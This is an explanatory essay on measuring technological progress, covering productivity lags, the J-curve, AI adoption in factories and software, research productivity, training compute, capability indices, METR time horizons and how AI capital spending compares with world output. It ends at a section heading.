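The electricity figure for the 1920s is the least secure. About 0.7 of the 0.98 points comes from a statistical comparison of industries, in which David and Wright attributed 2.4 points of manufacturing's annual TFP growth to individual motors. Manufacturing was about 30% of the economy, so the contribution to the whole economy was 0.3 × 2.4 ≈ 0.7 points. The rows for steam and ICT leave out gains of this kind. The spread of motors also coincided with a rise in labour costs that gave employers a strong reason to reorganise.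 Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and after 1920 an hour of industrial labour cost 50% to 70% more in real terms than ten years earlier.

The ICT rows make Solow's paradox look smaller than it did at the time. American labour productivity grew by 1.36% a year from 1974 to 1990, and ICT contributed half of that. Computers were already adding more to growth each year than steam ever had, and Crafts concluded that the real puzzle was why economists had expected so much so soon. His comparison somewhat overstates computers' contribution relative to steam's, because American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality and nobody has done the same for steam engines. He estimates that the adjustment adds a little under 0.2 percentage points, so ICT would still be ahead without it. After 1995 ICT's contribution doubled, and labour productivity growth rose from about 1.5% to 2.4% a year.

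These lags are a poor basis for forecasting because their length depends on when one starts counting. Electricity took about 40 years from the first commercial power stations to raise measured productivity. Computers took more than 40 years from the first commercial machines of the early 1950s, but less than 25 from the first microprocessor in 1971. For AI, one could start counting in the 1950s, in 2012 or with ChatGPT in 2022, and the expected date of the gains would shift by decades.

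### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) offers an explanation that depends less on analogy. A firm that adopts a major new technology also has to train its staff, redesign its procedures and adapt its software. This intangible investment takes working time and produces something valuable, but the national accounts omit much of it.

Suppose a firm's staff produce 100 units of output a year. For two years, a tenth of them work on reorganising the firm around a new computer system. Recorded output falls to 90 with the same number of staff, so recorded productivity falls by 10%, although the firm is also producing 10 units' worth of know-how each year. Afterwards everyone returns to ordinary work, and the know-how raises output to 104, so recorded productivity rises by 16%. True total factor productivity (TFP) has not changed, because the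 extra 4 units are the return on an investment of 20. Recorded TFP is first too low and then too high, and a graph of the error looks like the letter J.

For the economy as a whole, Brynjolfsson and colleagues derive

true TFP growth − recorded TFP growth = (m − 1) × s × (gI − gK)

Here s is recorded investment in the technology as a share of output, and m is the total value, including intangibles, that firms create with each recorded dollar. The last term is the growth rate of that investment minus the growth rate of the capital stock it builds. If investment is 2% of output, m is 10, and investment grows by 8% a year while the stock grows by 4%, the statistics understate TFP growth by 9 × 0.02 × 4 = 0.72 percentage points. If investment growth then drops to 2% a year while the stock still grows by 4%, they overstate it by 0.36 points. When investment and the stock grow at the same rate,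 the error disappears, however much firms spend on intangibles. This is why the correction for research and development, on which firms have spent steadily for decades, is close to zero.

To estimate m, the three economists use the stock market. If investors value a firm at more than its recorded assets, the difference may reflect intangibles. Earlier research had found that each dollar of computer capital was associated with about $12 of market value, with a standard error of 4. In their 2018 draft, the economists assumed a value of 10 for software and calculated that TFP at the start of 2017 was 18.2% higher than the official level. In their 2021 article, the correction for software and hardware together was 15.9% by the end of 2017, so the figure for software has presumably come down.

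This hidden output does not explain why productivity slowed after 2004. In a revised summary of the working paper, the correction was already 11.3% at the end of 2004 and rose to 15.9% over the next 13 years, which adds only about 0.3 percentage points a year to TFP growth. In the 2018 draft, correcting for intangibles made the slowdown larger, at 1.68 points instead of 1.23, because firms had built up intangibles even faster during the boom of the late 1990s.

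The method depends on share prices being accurate. If investors overvalue technology companies, the calculation counts the excess as intangible capital and overstates progress. This matters for AI because AI and technology shares accounted for about three quarters of the rise in the S&P 500 in 2025, according to *Measuring AI's economic impact* (Coyle, 2025).

### AI in American factories

Evidence from individual plants does not rely on stock market data. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau to survey manufacturers in 2017 and 2021, then linked the answers to official records of each plant's performance. Most of the AI they studied made predictions from data, for example to spot faulty products, and predates chatbots.

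McElheran and colleagues found that plants that used more AI had lower productivity at first. An increase of one standard deviation in AI use was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity. They also estimated a loss of about 44% for plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on whether they had people with the right skills, but they do not consider this figure typical.

The productivity losses were at least partly real. In the J-curve model, a firm going through the dip is producing know-how that statisticians don't count. But McElheran and colleagues found that plants were accumulating half-finished goods, buying robots and cutting staff. At older plants, about half of the TFP loss was associated with abandoning management practices that had worked well. That part of the loss is not hidden investment, and the plants may never recover it.

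Early adopters of AI later grew faster on average. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2% higher labour productivity growth between 2017 and 2021. This supports the idea of a delay, but the data cover only firms that survived. If the firms that did worst with AI closed, the survivors would look better than adopters as a whole. The data also don't show when the average adopter breaks even, because the survey did not record the year of adoption.

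Any effect on national figures was bound to be small, since few plants used much AI. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran et al., 2026) reports that 22.8% of plants used some AI in 2021, and that the share is far lower after allowing for how intensively they used it. In the Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses, which has asked about AI use since 2023, a firm that drafts a few emails with a chatbot also counts as much as one that has rebuilt its operations. So a rising share of users shows that AI is spreading, which is necessary for higher productivity but far from sufficient.

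### From code to finished software

Software is a good place to look for gains that are held up before they reach output, because programmers adopted generative AI early and leave detailed records of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, combined data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, with records of their use of AI tools. They compared developers who adopted a tool with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of recorded code changes by 40%. The increase was 140% with the addition of agents that work alongside the programmer, and 180% with agents that work on their own.

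Much less of the increase in coding reached users. According to MIT Sloan, the same developers started 50% more projects, and their releases rose by 30%, a sixth of the percentage increase in coding. App stores received more new apps, but total downloads did not rise to match. Demirer and colleagues attribute this gap to the human work that remains between writing code and releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means AI is a poor substitute for that work, so the work severely limits how much gets released.

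Flat downloads are weaker evidence than they seem, because people have limited time for apps and a better app may replace a worse one. The number of releases is also a crude measure of output, since one release can contain a little new code or a lot. But if AI had nearly tripled these developers' useful output, it would be surprising to see so little increase in either measure.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examines one obstacle, human review, at a company that had imposed a "2x" mandate for work with AI. AI came to write about 90% of the code changes that developers submitted for approval, and the number of submissions rose to 3.1 times its level in early 2025. The number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, and the median reviewer still commented on only about three changes a month. The company kept up by letting more changes bypass human reviewers. The share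 of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

This could be an early version of the change factory owners made when they gave up their shafts and belts, but it could also mean that the company is accumulating faults. Per developer, the total number of changes rose by a factor of 1.8, while the number that developers later reversed rose by a factor of 1.4, which is mildly reassuring. But developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem, and fewer people are now looking for problems.

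### Telling delay from failure

The claim that a new technology needs time to raise productivity can excuse any result, because whenever productivity fails to rise, proponents can say the gains are still to come. With Watt's engine as the precedent, they could say this about AI until the end of the century. The precedents are also a biased sample, since historians study steam, electricity and computers because they succeeded. Like those technologies, supersonic airliners had no visible effect on national productivity in their first decade, but they never had one later.

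Coyle calls GDP growth a lagging indicator of structural change at best, and points out that the measured gains from steam and electricity were surprisingly modest even when they arrived. She thinks it would be absurd to conclude that these technologies were not transformative. That is fair, but someone who expects the measured gains from AI to stay small even in the long run can't use future productivity figures to show that AI is transformative, and needs other evidence.

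The J-curve is easier to test because it requires firms to spend heavily on something. Each dollar of hidden investment lowers recorded output by at most a dollar. Hidden investment would have to rise by 5% of GDP to take a percentage point off recorded growth every year for five years. In the United States that is more than $1.5 trillion a year, or roughly one working hour in every twenty. Surveys of how employees spend their time could detect a shift of that size. If firms are buying AI subscriptions but doing little training or reorganisation, hidden investment can't explain missing growth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose a similar test for whether a technology is general-purpose, based on whether spending on it brings substantial intangible investment. Coyle recommends collecting data on time use and on how firms organise their work, but notes that little exists.

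A delay should also show up as differences between firms and between industries. During the 1920s, the American industries that had electrified more also gained more output per unit of capital, and the link grew stronger over the decade. For AI, the equivalent is a widening gap in output or profit between early adopters and similar firms that waited. The comparison has to include adopters that went out of business, and it can't rely on the number of code changes, which can almost triple with little effect on output or profit. In software, releases should begin to catch up with code as companies change how they test and approve it. If releases still rise by only a sixth as much as coding after several more years, the human bottleneck will probably last.

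Finally, anyone who claims that productivity gains are delayed should say in advance when they expect them to appear. The early adopters that McElheran and colleagues studied were growing faster within about four years. Someone who expects generative AI to follow the same course could predict that firms which adopted it seriously in 2024 will have higher TFP than comparable firms by 2028. If they don't, that person should either lower their estimate of how much AI can raise productivity, or identify the specific obstacle that prevented the gains and say when they expect it to be overcome.

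## Measuring research and AI progress directly

Every correction so far starts from output. Research also leaves direct evidence, such as the number of researchers, their patents and, in AI, the computing power and test results of each new model. An identity connects this evidence to technological progress:

technological improvement = research effort × research productivity

Suppose 1,000 plant breeders raise wheat yields by 2% a year, or 0.002% per breeder. If twenty years later it takes 2,000 breeders to achieve the same 2%, research productivity has halved. The rate of improvement stays constant whenever research effort grows as fast as research productivity falls.

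### Steady growth from rising effort

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) applies this identity to American industries, products and firms. Its best-known example is Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The paper estimates that the number of researchers needed to keep up this pace rose more than 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 7% a year.

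For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by dividing spending on research and similar investment by the wage of a man with a college degree, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. This measure has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while TFP growth has fallen somewhat. Research productivity has therefore fallen by a factor of about 41, or more than 5% a year. It halves every 13 years, so the United States has to double its research effort that often to keep growth constant.

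TFP has all the faults described in earlier sections, but they matter less here because most of the 41-fold fall in research productivity comes from growth in research effort. Effort rose by a factor of 23, while TFP growth slowed by a factor of only 1.8. For research productivity to have stayed constant, true TFP growth would have to be 23 times as high as in the 1930s, which is more than any plausible error in price indexes could explain.

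The same arithmetic shows how much a steady growth rate can hide. Economists often assume that research productivity falls as the level of technology rises, because the easier discoveries come first. In the notation of Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*,

gA = Z / A^(1 − φ)

Here gA is TFP growth, A is the level of technology, Z is research effort, and φ is a number below one. The lower φ is, the faster research gets harder. If TFP had been growing by 1% a year, with effort rising by 5.3% a year to sustain it, and effort then stopped rising, TFP growth would fall to 0.95% after one year and 0.79% after five, and would take about 19 years to halve. The end of growth in research effort would therefore not be visible in the growth figures for years, even if inventions raised measured productivity immediately.

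### Disputes over what counts as an idea

Whether research productivity has fallen depends on what one counts as a unit of progress. Bloom and colleagues define ideas so that a constant flow of them produces constant percentage growth. Under that definition, research productivity for Moore's law fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues use the same data but assume that each idea adds a fixed number of transistors. Chips gained transistors about 1.16 million times faster in 2014 than in 1971, with 18 times as many researchers, so research productivity rose about 64,000-fold under this definition.

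They also object that the definition changes between case studies. For medical research, Bloom and colleagues count years of life saved instead of percentage gains, because life expectancy has risen roughly in a straight line. If economists choose the unit to make past progress look constant, measured research productivity must fall whenever the number of researchers rises.

This is a good objection to the word "ideas", and Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" might have been a more accurate title. The objection matters much less when the question is how much research it takes to sustain a growth rate. Percentages are the right measure for that, because growth rates are percentages and the same absolute gain matters less as the total grows. A million extra transistors transformed a chip in 1985 but make no noticeable difference to one today.

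Guzey and colleagues have a stronger objection to generalising from narrow fields. Research on any one technology probably gets harder as the technology matures, but new fields keep opening. Someone studying vacuum tubes would have learned little about the future of computing. Bloom and colleagues recognise the problem and rely on the economy-wide figures to address it, so their general conclusion depends on TFP more than the chip example suggests.

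### Disputes over effort, and where the loss occurs

Counting researchers misses changes in their average ability. Ekerdt and Wu argue that this average has fallen, because the share of American workers employed in research has tripled since the 1960s and the additional recruits were on average less suited to it. Researchers who left for other work had earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that people close to choosing other work are weaker than the average researcher. From this pay gap and the spread of earnings, they estimate that researchers' average ability fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, mainly because many more people went to college.

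A fall of 49% over 57 years is about 1.2% a year, which would explain a noticeable part of the decline in research productivity, but far from all of it. The distinction between falling average ability and a shortage of easy discoveries matters more for forecasts, because the fall in ability should stop once the research workforce stops growing faster than the population, whereas the shortage would persist. Separating the two raises the long-run growth rate that standard models predict by a factor of 1.85, or half a percentage point a year. The estimate assumes that pay reflects research ability, which is doubtful for scientists who accept lower pay for work they enjoy, although the model partly accounts for such preferences.

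Research productivity also combines two steps that may change separately:

research productivity = (ideas per unit of effort) × (growth per idea)

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) uses 45 years of data on the patents of all American firms. Patents per unit of research input have been rising. Firms whose patents grow faster also have faster growth in labour productivity, and that relationship has been fairly steady. But the average firm's growth, after allowing for its patents, has declined. An essay in *Asterisk* similarly suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell rather than harder to find.

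If that is right, slow growth understates how much firms are inventing, and the problem lies somewhere between invention and sale. But patent counts are a weak measure of invention. Firms may file more patents per discovery than they used to, which would make ideas look more plentiful than they are. To settle the question, we need to know which patents were important.

### Finding breakthroughs in the text of patents

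Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, tried to identify important patents by comparing the wording of more than nine million American patents. They assumed that a breakthrough patent's wording differs from that of earlier patents and resembles that of many later ones. Patent offices have recorded citations consistently only since 1947, but the text of patents goes back to the nineteenth century.

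The comparison gives more weight to words that were rare when the earlier of two patents appeared. Nikola Tesla's 1888 patent for an electric motor was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current". Tens of thousands of later patents used it too, so a standard method would treat the phrase as commonplace and miss its significance. Kelly and colleagues judge its rarity as of 1888. They then score the similarity of each pair of patents from 0 to 1 and calculate

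importance = similarity to patents of the next 10 years / similarity to patents of the previous 5 years

where each similarity is a sum over all the patents in the period. After subtracting the average for each year, they call the top 10% of all patents breakthroughs and count them per head of population.

In a check on about 250 famous inventions, the method ranked them at the 74th percentile for importance on average, compared with the 54th when ranked by citations. It still makes bad mistakes, such as putting pasteurisation and Morse code in the bottom fifth.

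The index has three peaks: 1870 to 1880, with the telephone, electric light and better railways; 1920 to 1935, with plastics and other chemicals; and 1985 to the end of the data in 2010, with computing, genetics and telecommunications. After 1948, an increase of one standard deviation in the index was associated with TFP growth about 0.5 percentage points a year faster over the following decade. From 1889 to 1957, the same increase was associated with labour productivity growth 1.5 to 2 percentage points a year faster.

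The peaks match productivity growth only loosely. The peak of the 1920s and 1930s coincides with rapid TFP growth, first in manufacturing and then in the wider economy. The electrical inventions of the 1870s and 1880s had their largest measured effect about forty years later. The most recent peak covers both the productivity boom of 1995 to 2004 and the slowdown that followed. According to Poets&Quants (2019), Kelly and his co-authors accept that productivity growth has slowed but still consider the current wave of innovation comparable to the earlier ones.

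With only three waves in 170 years, the statistical link rests on few independent episodes. Subtracting each year's average removes any improvement that all patents share, so the index counts patents that stand out from their contemporaries. Software firms increasingly patent their work, which may inflate the latest peak because each patent then has more similar successors. The method needs ten years of later patents, so it can't yet assess the inventions behind today's AI.

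### Computing power and algorithms

AI developers produce evidence much faster. The most common measure of their effort is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020 (with a 90% interval of 4 to 6), doubling every 5.2 months. Training xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest runs with a public estimate, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

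Developers have achieved this growth by using more chips, buying better ones and running them for longer. Training runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year, but Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. The longest runs would reach that limit around 2027. If run lengths then stopped growing and nothing else changed, the yearly growth factor would drop from 5 to about 3.6. That would still exceed the 2.5-fold yearly growth in the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, so the largest training runs would take a growing share of all new chips, which can't continue indefinitely.

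Compute measures what goes into a model, but a developer can waste it or use better methods to get more from the same amount. Algorithmic efficiency measures the gains from better methods. To estimate it, researchers fit a formula that predicts a model's performance from its compute and date, then calculate how much less compute a later model needs for the same performance.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates from language models released between 2012 and 2023 that the compute required to reach a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Efficiency therefore improves by a factor of about 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Korinek and McKelvey's totals for AI output imply the same central figure, so their estimate for training is subject to the same uncertainty.

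Algorithmic progress may not have a single rate. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations of the period on small models and, after adding others from the literature, could account for less than a 100-fold gain, compared with the 22,000-fold gain implied by the earlier work. Over eleven years, these totals correspond to yearly factors of about 1.5 and 2.5. Most of the difference came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of compute, so better algorithms and more compute are not independent, and multiplying their growth rates can credit algorithms with gains that only appear at large scale.

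Both papers also measure how well a model predicts text. They provide little information about methods developed since 2023 that train a finished model to reason through problems. These methods account for much of the recent improvement.

### What the models can do

Capabilities can be measured without knowing how a developer achieved its results. A single benchmark is useful for only a short time, because early models all fail it and later ones all pass. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale. A statistical model estimates each AI model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so an AI model gets more credit for doing well on a hard benchmark. Two AI models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared through other models tested on both benchmarks.

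Epoch AI's Capabilities Index scores AI models on a scale that sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 167. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models not trained to reason. The index covers only what benchmarks test, mostly well-defined problems with checkable answers. A developer that trains its models on similar problems will raise their scores more than their usefulness.

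METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mainly in software, and records how often a model completes each one. Models usually succeed less often on longer tasks. METR fits a curve to this relationship to find a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A time horizon of two hours refers to tasks that take a person two hours, however long the AI takes.

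*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) puts the horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though METR later found that its method had overstated recent values by up to 20%. On the original figures, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for the stricter horizon at which models succeed 80% of the time.

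In May 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, but warned that it can't measure reliably beyond that because it has too few long tasks. The measure therefore can't currently show whether the trend has continued. An AI with a 16-hour horizon also fails about half its attempts at tasks of that length, and METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, unlike most work, so the horizon doesn't show that an AI can do two days of any office job.

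| Measure | Unit | Growth per year | Doubling time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World real GDP | Money at constant prices | About 3% | About 23 years | Fast-improving products may have little weight |
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations | 5-fold | 5.2 months | Measures an input |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Compute needed for a fixed result | 2.8-fold (1.8 to 5.3) | 8 months (5 to 14) | Depends on scale and leaves out recent methods |
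| Epoch Capabilities Index | Points | 14 points | None | No natural zero, and limited to benchmarks |
| METR time horizon | Length of task for a skilled person | 7-fold to 17-fold | 3 to 4 months | Unreliable above 16 hours |

### Why the percentages can't be compared

Compute is an input to AI development, and results improve much more slowly than the amount of compute used. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that a language model's prediction error falls roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.05. Five times the compute, which is one year's growth at 400%, therefore lowers the error by only about 8%. Dividing the 400% row by the world economy's 3% does not show that AI is advancing more than a hundred times faster than the economy.

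Measures of capability disagree in the same way. Over one year, the same models could gain 14 ECI points from a score of 150, a rise of 9%, while their time horizon doubles every 4.2 months and so grows by more than 600%. If Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every ECI score, the rankings and the gaps between models would not change, but the same 14-point gain would be a rise of 28%.

Whether progress looks steady or explosive also depends on the scale. At these rates, each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to a gain of about five ECI points, so the same progress can appear as a straight line on an ECI graph and an exponential curve on a time-horizon graph. Comparing a measure with its own past is safer. The rise in the ECI trend from 6 to 14 points a year is evidence of acceleration, because subtracting a constant from every score would not change either rate. It is still weaker evidence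 than a change in a physical quantity, because a point near the top of the scale may not represent the same improvement as a point near the bottom.

### Choosing a measure

The choice of measure should depend on the claim in dispute. TFP corrected for utilisation is still the natural starting point for testing whether technological progress across the whole economy sped up or slowed down over a decade, and text-based patent indexes can check it for periods that ended at least ten years ago. Testing whether research is getting harder requires measuring both effort and results in the same field, with a unit of progress chosen before looking at the data. Training compute and chip sales bear directly on the claim that AI developers are running out of room to grow. Test scores are less direct evidence because better algorithms could keep raising them for a while even if the claim were true.

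The ECI is currently a better guide than METR's tasks to whether AI itself is improving faster, because those tasks no longer challenge the best models enough. When both can be measured, agreement between them is stronger evidence than a precise figure from either, since they use different units and have different weaknesses. Algorithmic efficiency is suited to estimating how soon a developer with less compute could match today's leading model, but the estimate should be a range. If the developer had one-hundredth of the leader's compute and its compute didn't grow, better algorithms would close the gap in about four and a half years at the central rate of progress, just under three at the top of the interval and almost eight at the bottom.

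Testing an AI system on work from a particular job gives better evidence of whether it can do that job than broader measures do. An accountancy firm, for example, could have the system do the bookkeeping from last year's receipts and compare the result with the accounts its staff produced.

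## Working out how AI research budgets depend on the size of the economy

The computing power behind leading AI models grows several-fold a year, while the world economy grows by about 3%. The two can differ this much for years because AI developers draw on a small but rising share of output:

AI budget = share of output × output

The AI research budget equals economic output times the share of output spent on AI research, so the budget's logarithmic growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of the share and of output. A share that starts close to zero can double many times, but it can't exceed one, and in practice it will stop rising long before that. Once it does, the budget grows only as fast as output.

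### One year of spending, split in two

After their first-quarter results in 2026, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital expenditure (capex) of $725 billion for the year, 77% more than the $410 billion they spent in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion*. Suppose output in current money grows by 5%. The share of output that these companies invest then rises by a factor of 1.77 / 1.05, or about 1.69, and in logarithms

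ln 1.77 = ln 1.69 + ln 1.05

0.571 = 0.522 + 0.049

Economic growth contributes 0.049 of the 0.571, less than a tenth. If output had not grown and the share had followed the same path, the budget would still have grown by about 69%. A stagnant economy might have led the companies to invest less, but that effect would appear as a lower share.

The economy matters more over longer periods. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) cites a Bloomberg count in which the same four companies spent $31 billion a decade ago and $359 billion in 2025 (lower than the 2025 total above). Output growth of 5% a year would account for about a fifth of that increase.

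The plans changed little during the rest of the year. In late October, *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put the companies' latest guidance at $720 billion to $740 billion. Some of the extra money does not buy more computing, since Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its budget to higher memory chip prices.

### How much of the money goes to research

Capex differs from research spending because it pays for buildings and chips that last for years, and their owners also use them for advertising, search and cloud customers. OpenAI and Anthropic do much of their research on rented machines, so they record the rent as a running cost, and the machines are part of another company's capex.

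How developers divide their computing between research and serving users is a better guide. The OpenAI figures below are estimates by Epoch AI, the latest from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The Anthropic figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which estimates the split from the company's share prospectus.

| Developer and period | Research, training and internal use | Serving users |
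|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About three quarters | About a quarter |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | At least 52% | At most 44% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least 66% | At most 27% |

The research share fell at one company and rose at the other, so there is no single trend to extrapolate. Anthropic's figure also includes staff use of Claude for everyday work. The company reports that customers want more computing than it has, so it could sell some of the capacity it keeps for itself, and could shift computing between research and customers in either direction. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, but only a tenth of that on the final training runs of models it released.

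The developers also have only part of the world's AI computing power. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power together had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. If they used half to two thirds of their share for research, that research accounted for at most a quarter to a third of the total.

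A developer can therefore expand its research for a while by taking over capacity from other users, without any rise in world spending on AI. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's AI computing. If they quadrupled their computing every year while the world total tripled, a 20% share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, they could grow hardly any faster than the industry.

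### When the share would reach 2%, 5% and 10%

Epoch AI expects worldwide AI capex to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. World output was $118 trillion in 2025, according to a World Bank figure in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, and 5% growth would bring it to $124 trillion. AI capex would then be about 0.8% of world output. The time it takes to reach a higher share is

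years = ln(target share / 0.8%) / ln(growth factor of spending / growth factor of output)

The table assumes that output keeps growing by 5% a year before adjusting for inflation. The top row extends the trend in Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*, which covers the four companies and Oracle.

| Annual growth in AI capex | 2% of world output | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
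| 70% | 2028 | 2030 | 2031 |
| 40% | 2029 | 2032 | 2035 |
| 20% | 2033 | 2040 | 2045 |

The growth rate of output hardly affects these dates. Halving it to 2.5% brings the last date in the top row forward by only three or four months. Even a world economy twice as large would postpone the dates in that row by only 17 months.

Past investment booms give some idea of which of these shares are realistic, but economists usually measure booms against the output of one country. American GDP is about a quarter of the world's, so 2% of world output equals nearly 8% of American GDP, 5% equals about 19%, and 10% equals about 38%.

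In *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*, Slok (2026) puts the peak of American telecoms investment at 1.2% of GDP in 2000 and that of housing at 6.6% in 2005. For railways there is only a rough comparison. Paul Kedrosky, an analyst quoted by Willison (2025), estimated that investment in AI data centres had reached about a fifth of the railway peak, relative to GDP. Slok puts investment by the largest technology companies at 1.4% of GDP in 2025, which would put the railway peak at about 7%. Wartime programmes vary far more, from roughly 0.4% of American GDP for the Manhattan Project in its most expensive year to around 40% for the whole American war effort at its height.

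If American companies paid for everything, then, spending 2% of world output on AI capex would be comparable to the railway boom, and 10% would require something like a war economy. Buyers in other countries would share the cost, which makes 2% easier to reach. But Kedrosky also points out that AI data centres need new hardware frequently, whereas railways lasted for generations. Companies have to keep spending just to maintain their computing capacity, so a high share of output is harder to sustain.

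Such percentages depend heavily on what you count. A trillion dollars of worldwide AI capital spending is about 3% of American GDP. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, counts only AI infrastructure built in the United States and gets about 0.8% for the first quarter of 2026. Only the narrower figure is relevant to how much the boom adds to measured American growth.

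Financial analysts don't expect the share to reach even 2% this decade. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows the largest companies spending $777 billion in 2026, about $1.1 trillion in 2027, and between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year after that until 2030. If world output grows 5% a year, their spending would peak at just below 0.9% of it in 2028. In February, the four companies' plans for 2026 totaled around $650 billion, which turned out to be too low. But an overshoot of some 12% within a year doesn't show that a forecast for 2030 is wrong by a factor of five.

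Once spending on AI computing stops rising as a share of output, computing power grows much more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If spending grew only as fast as output, at 5% a year, the computing power that companies buy each year would grow by about 37% (1.05 × 1.3), compared with the recent 150%.

AI could lift this limit by making the economy grow faster. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers use most of the world's computing capacity, quadrupling that capacity every year would require capital spending to more than double annually. It considers this feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates growth. But even if world output grew by 30% a year, companies spending a constant share of it on computing could buy only about 69% more computing each year.

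### What slower growth in computing would do to AI

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate the effect on METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency improves through experiments, which also use compute. If training and experiments grow at the same rate, the long-run result in logarithmic growth rates is

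gH = e·(1 + k)·gC

Here gH is the growth of the time horizon and gC is the growth of compute for research and training. The letter e is the elasticity of the horizon with respect to training compute, and k is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency that goes with 1% more experimental compute. The paper's values are about 0.45 for e and 0.95 for k, so horizon growth is about 0.89 times compute growth. If compute quadruples every year, the horizon doubles about every seven months, close to the average since 2019. If compute grows by 37% a year, as it might once the share stops rising, the horizon doubles about every two and a half years.

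Whitfill and colleagues apply the model to OpenAI's projection of its spending, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. An AI that succeeds half the time at month-long tasks would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because developers would have to make more of the progress toward them after the slowdown began.

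Whitfill and colleagues tested the link between compute and the horizon by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share the same algorithms. The relationship was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales, with some flattening at the top. If that flattening is real, additional compute extends the horizon less than the main forecast assumes, and the delay for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven.

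The evidence that compute drove the trend is weaker. Compute and time horizons both grew exponentially, but so did OpenAI's staff. Whitfill and colleagues tested a version in which human researchers also matter, and found that halving compute growth would reduce horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%. The recent doubling time of about four months is a bigger problem, because the formula then implies that compute grew about tenfold a year, whereas OpenAI's grew about fourfold. Something else must have contributed, perhaps the newer methods of training models to reason.

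The model also assumes that AI researchers can't speed up algorithmic progress without more chips. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers expected limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, though more investment in algorithms would make up part of the loss. But they thought AI would automate much of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which would speed progress up. The forecast of a seven-year delay is therefore best read as conditional on compute remaining the bottleneck.

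The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the cost of running the models has been rising exponentially and that some models now cost almost as much per hour as a person. If so, part of the growth in time horizons came from spending more on each task, and developers could not keep increasing that spending for long on a fixed budget.

### What improves without a bigger budget

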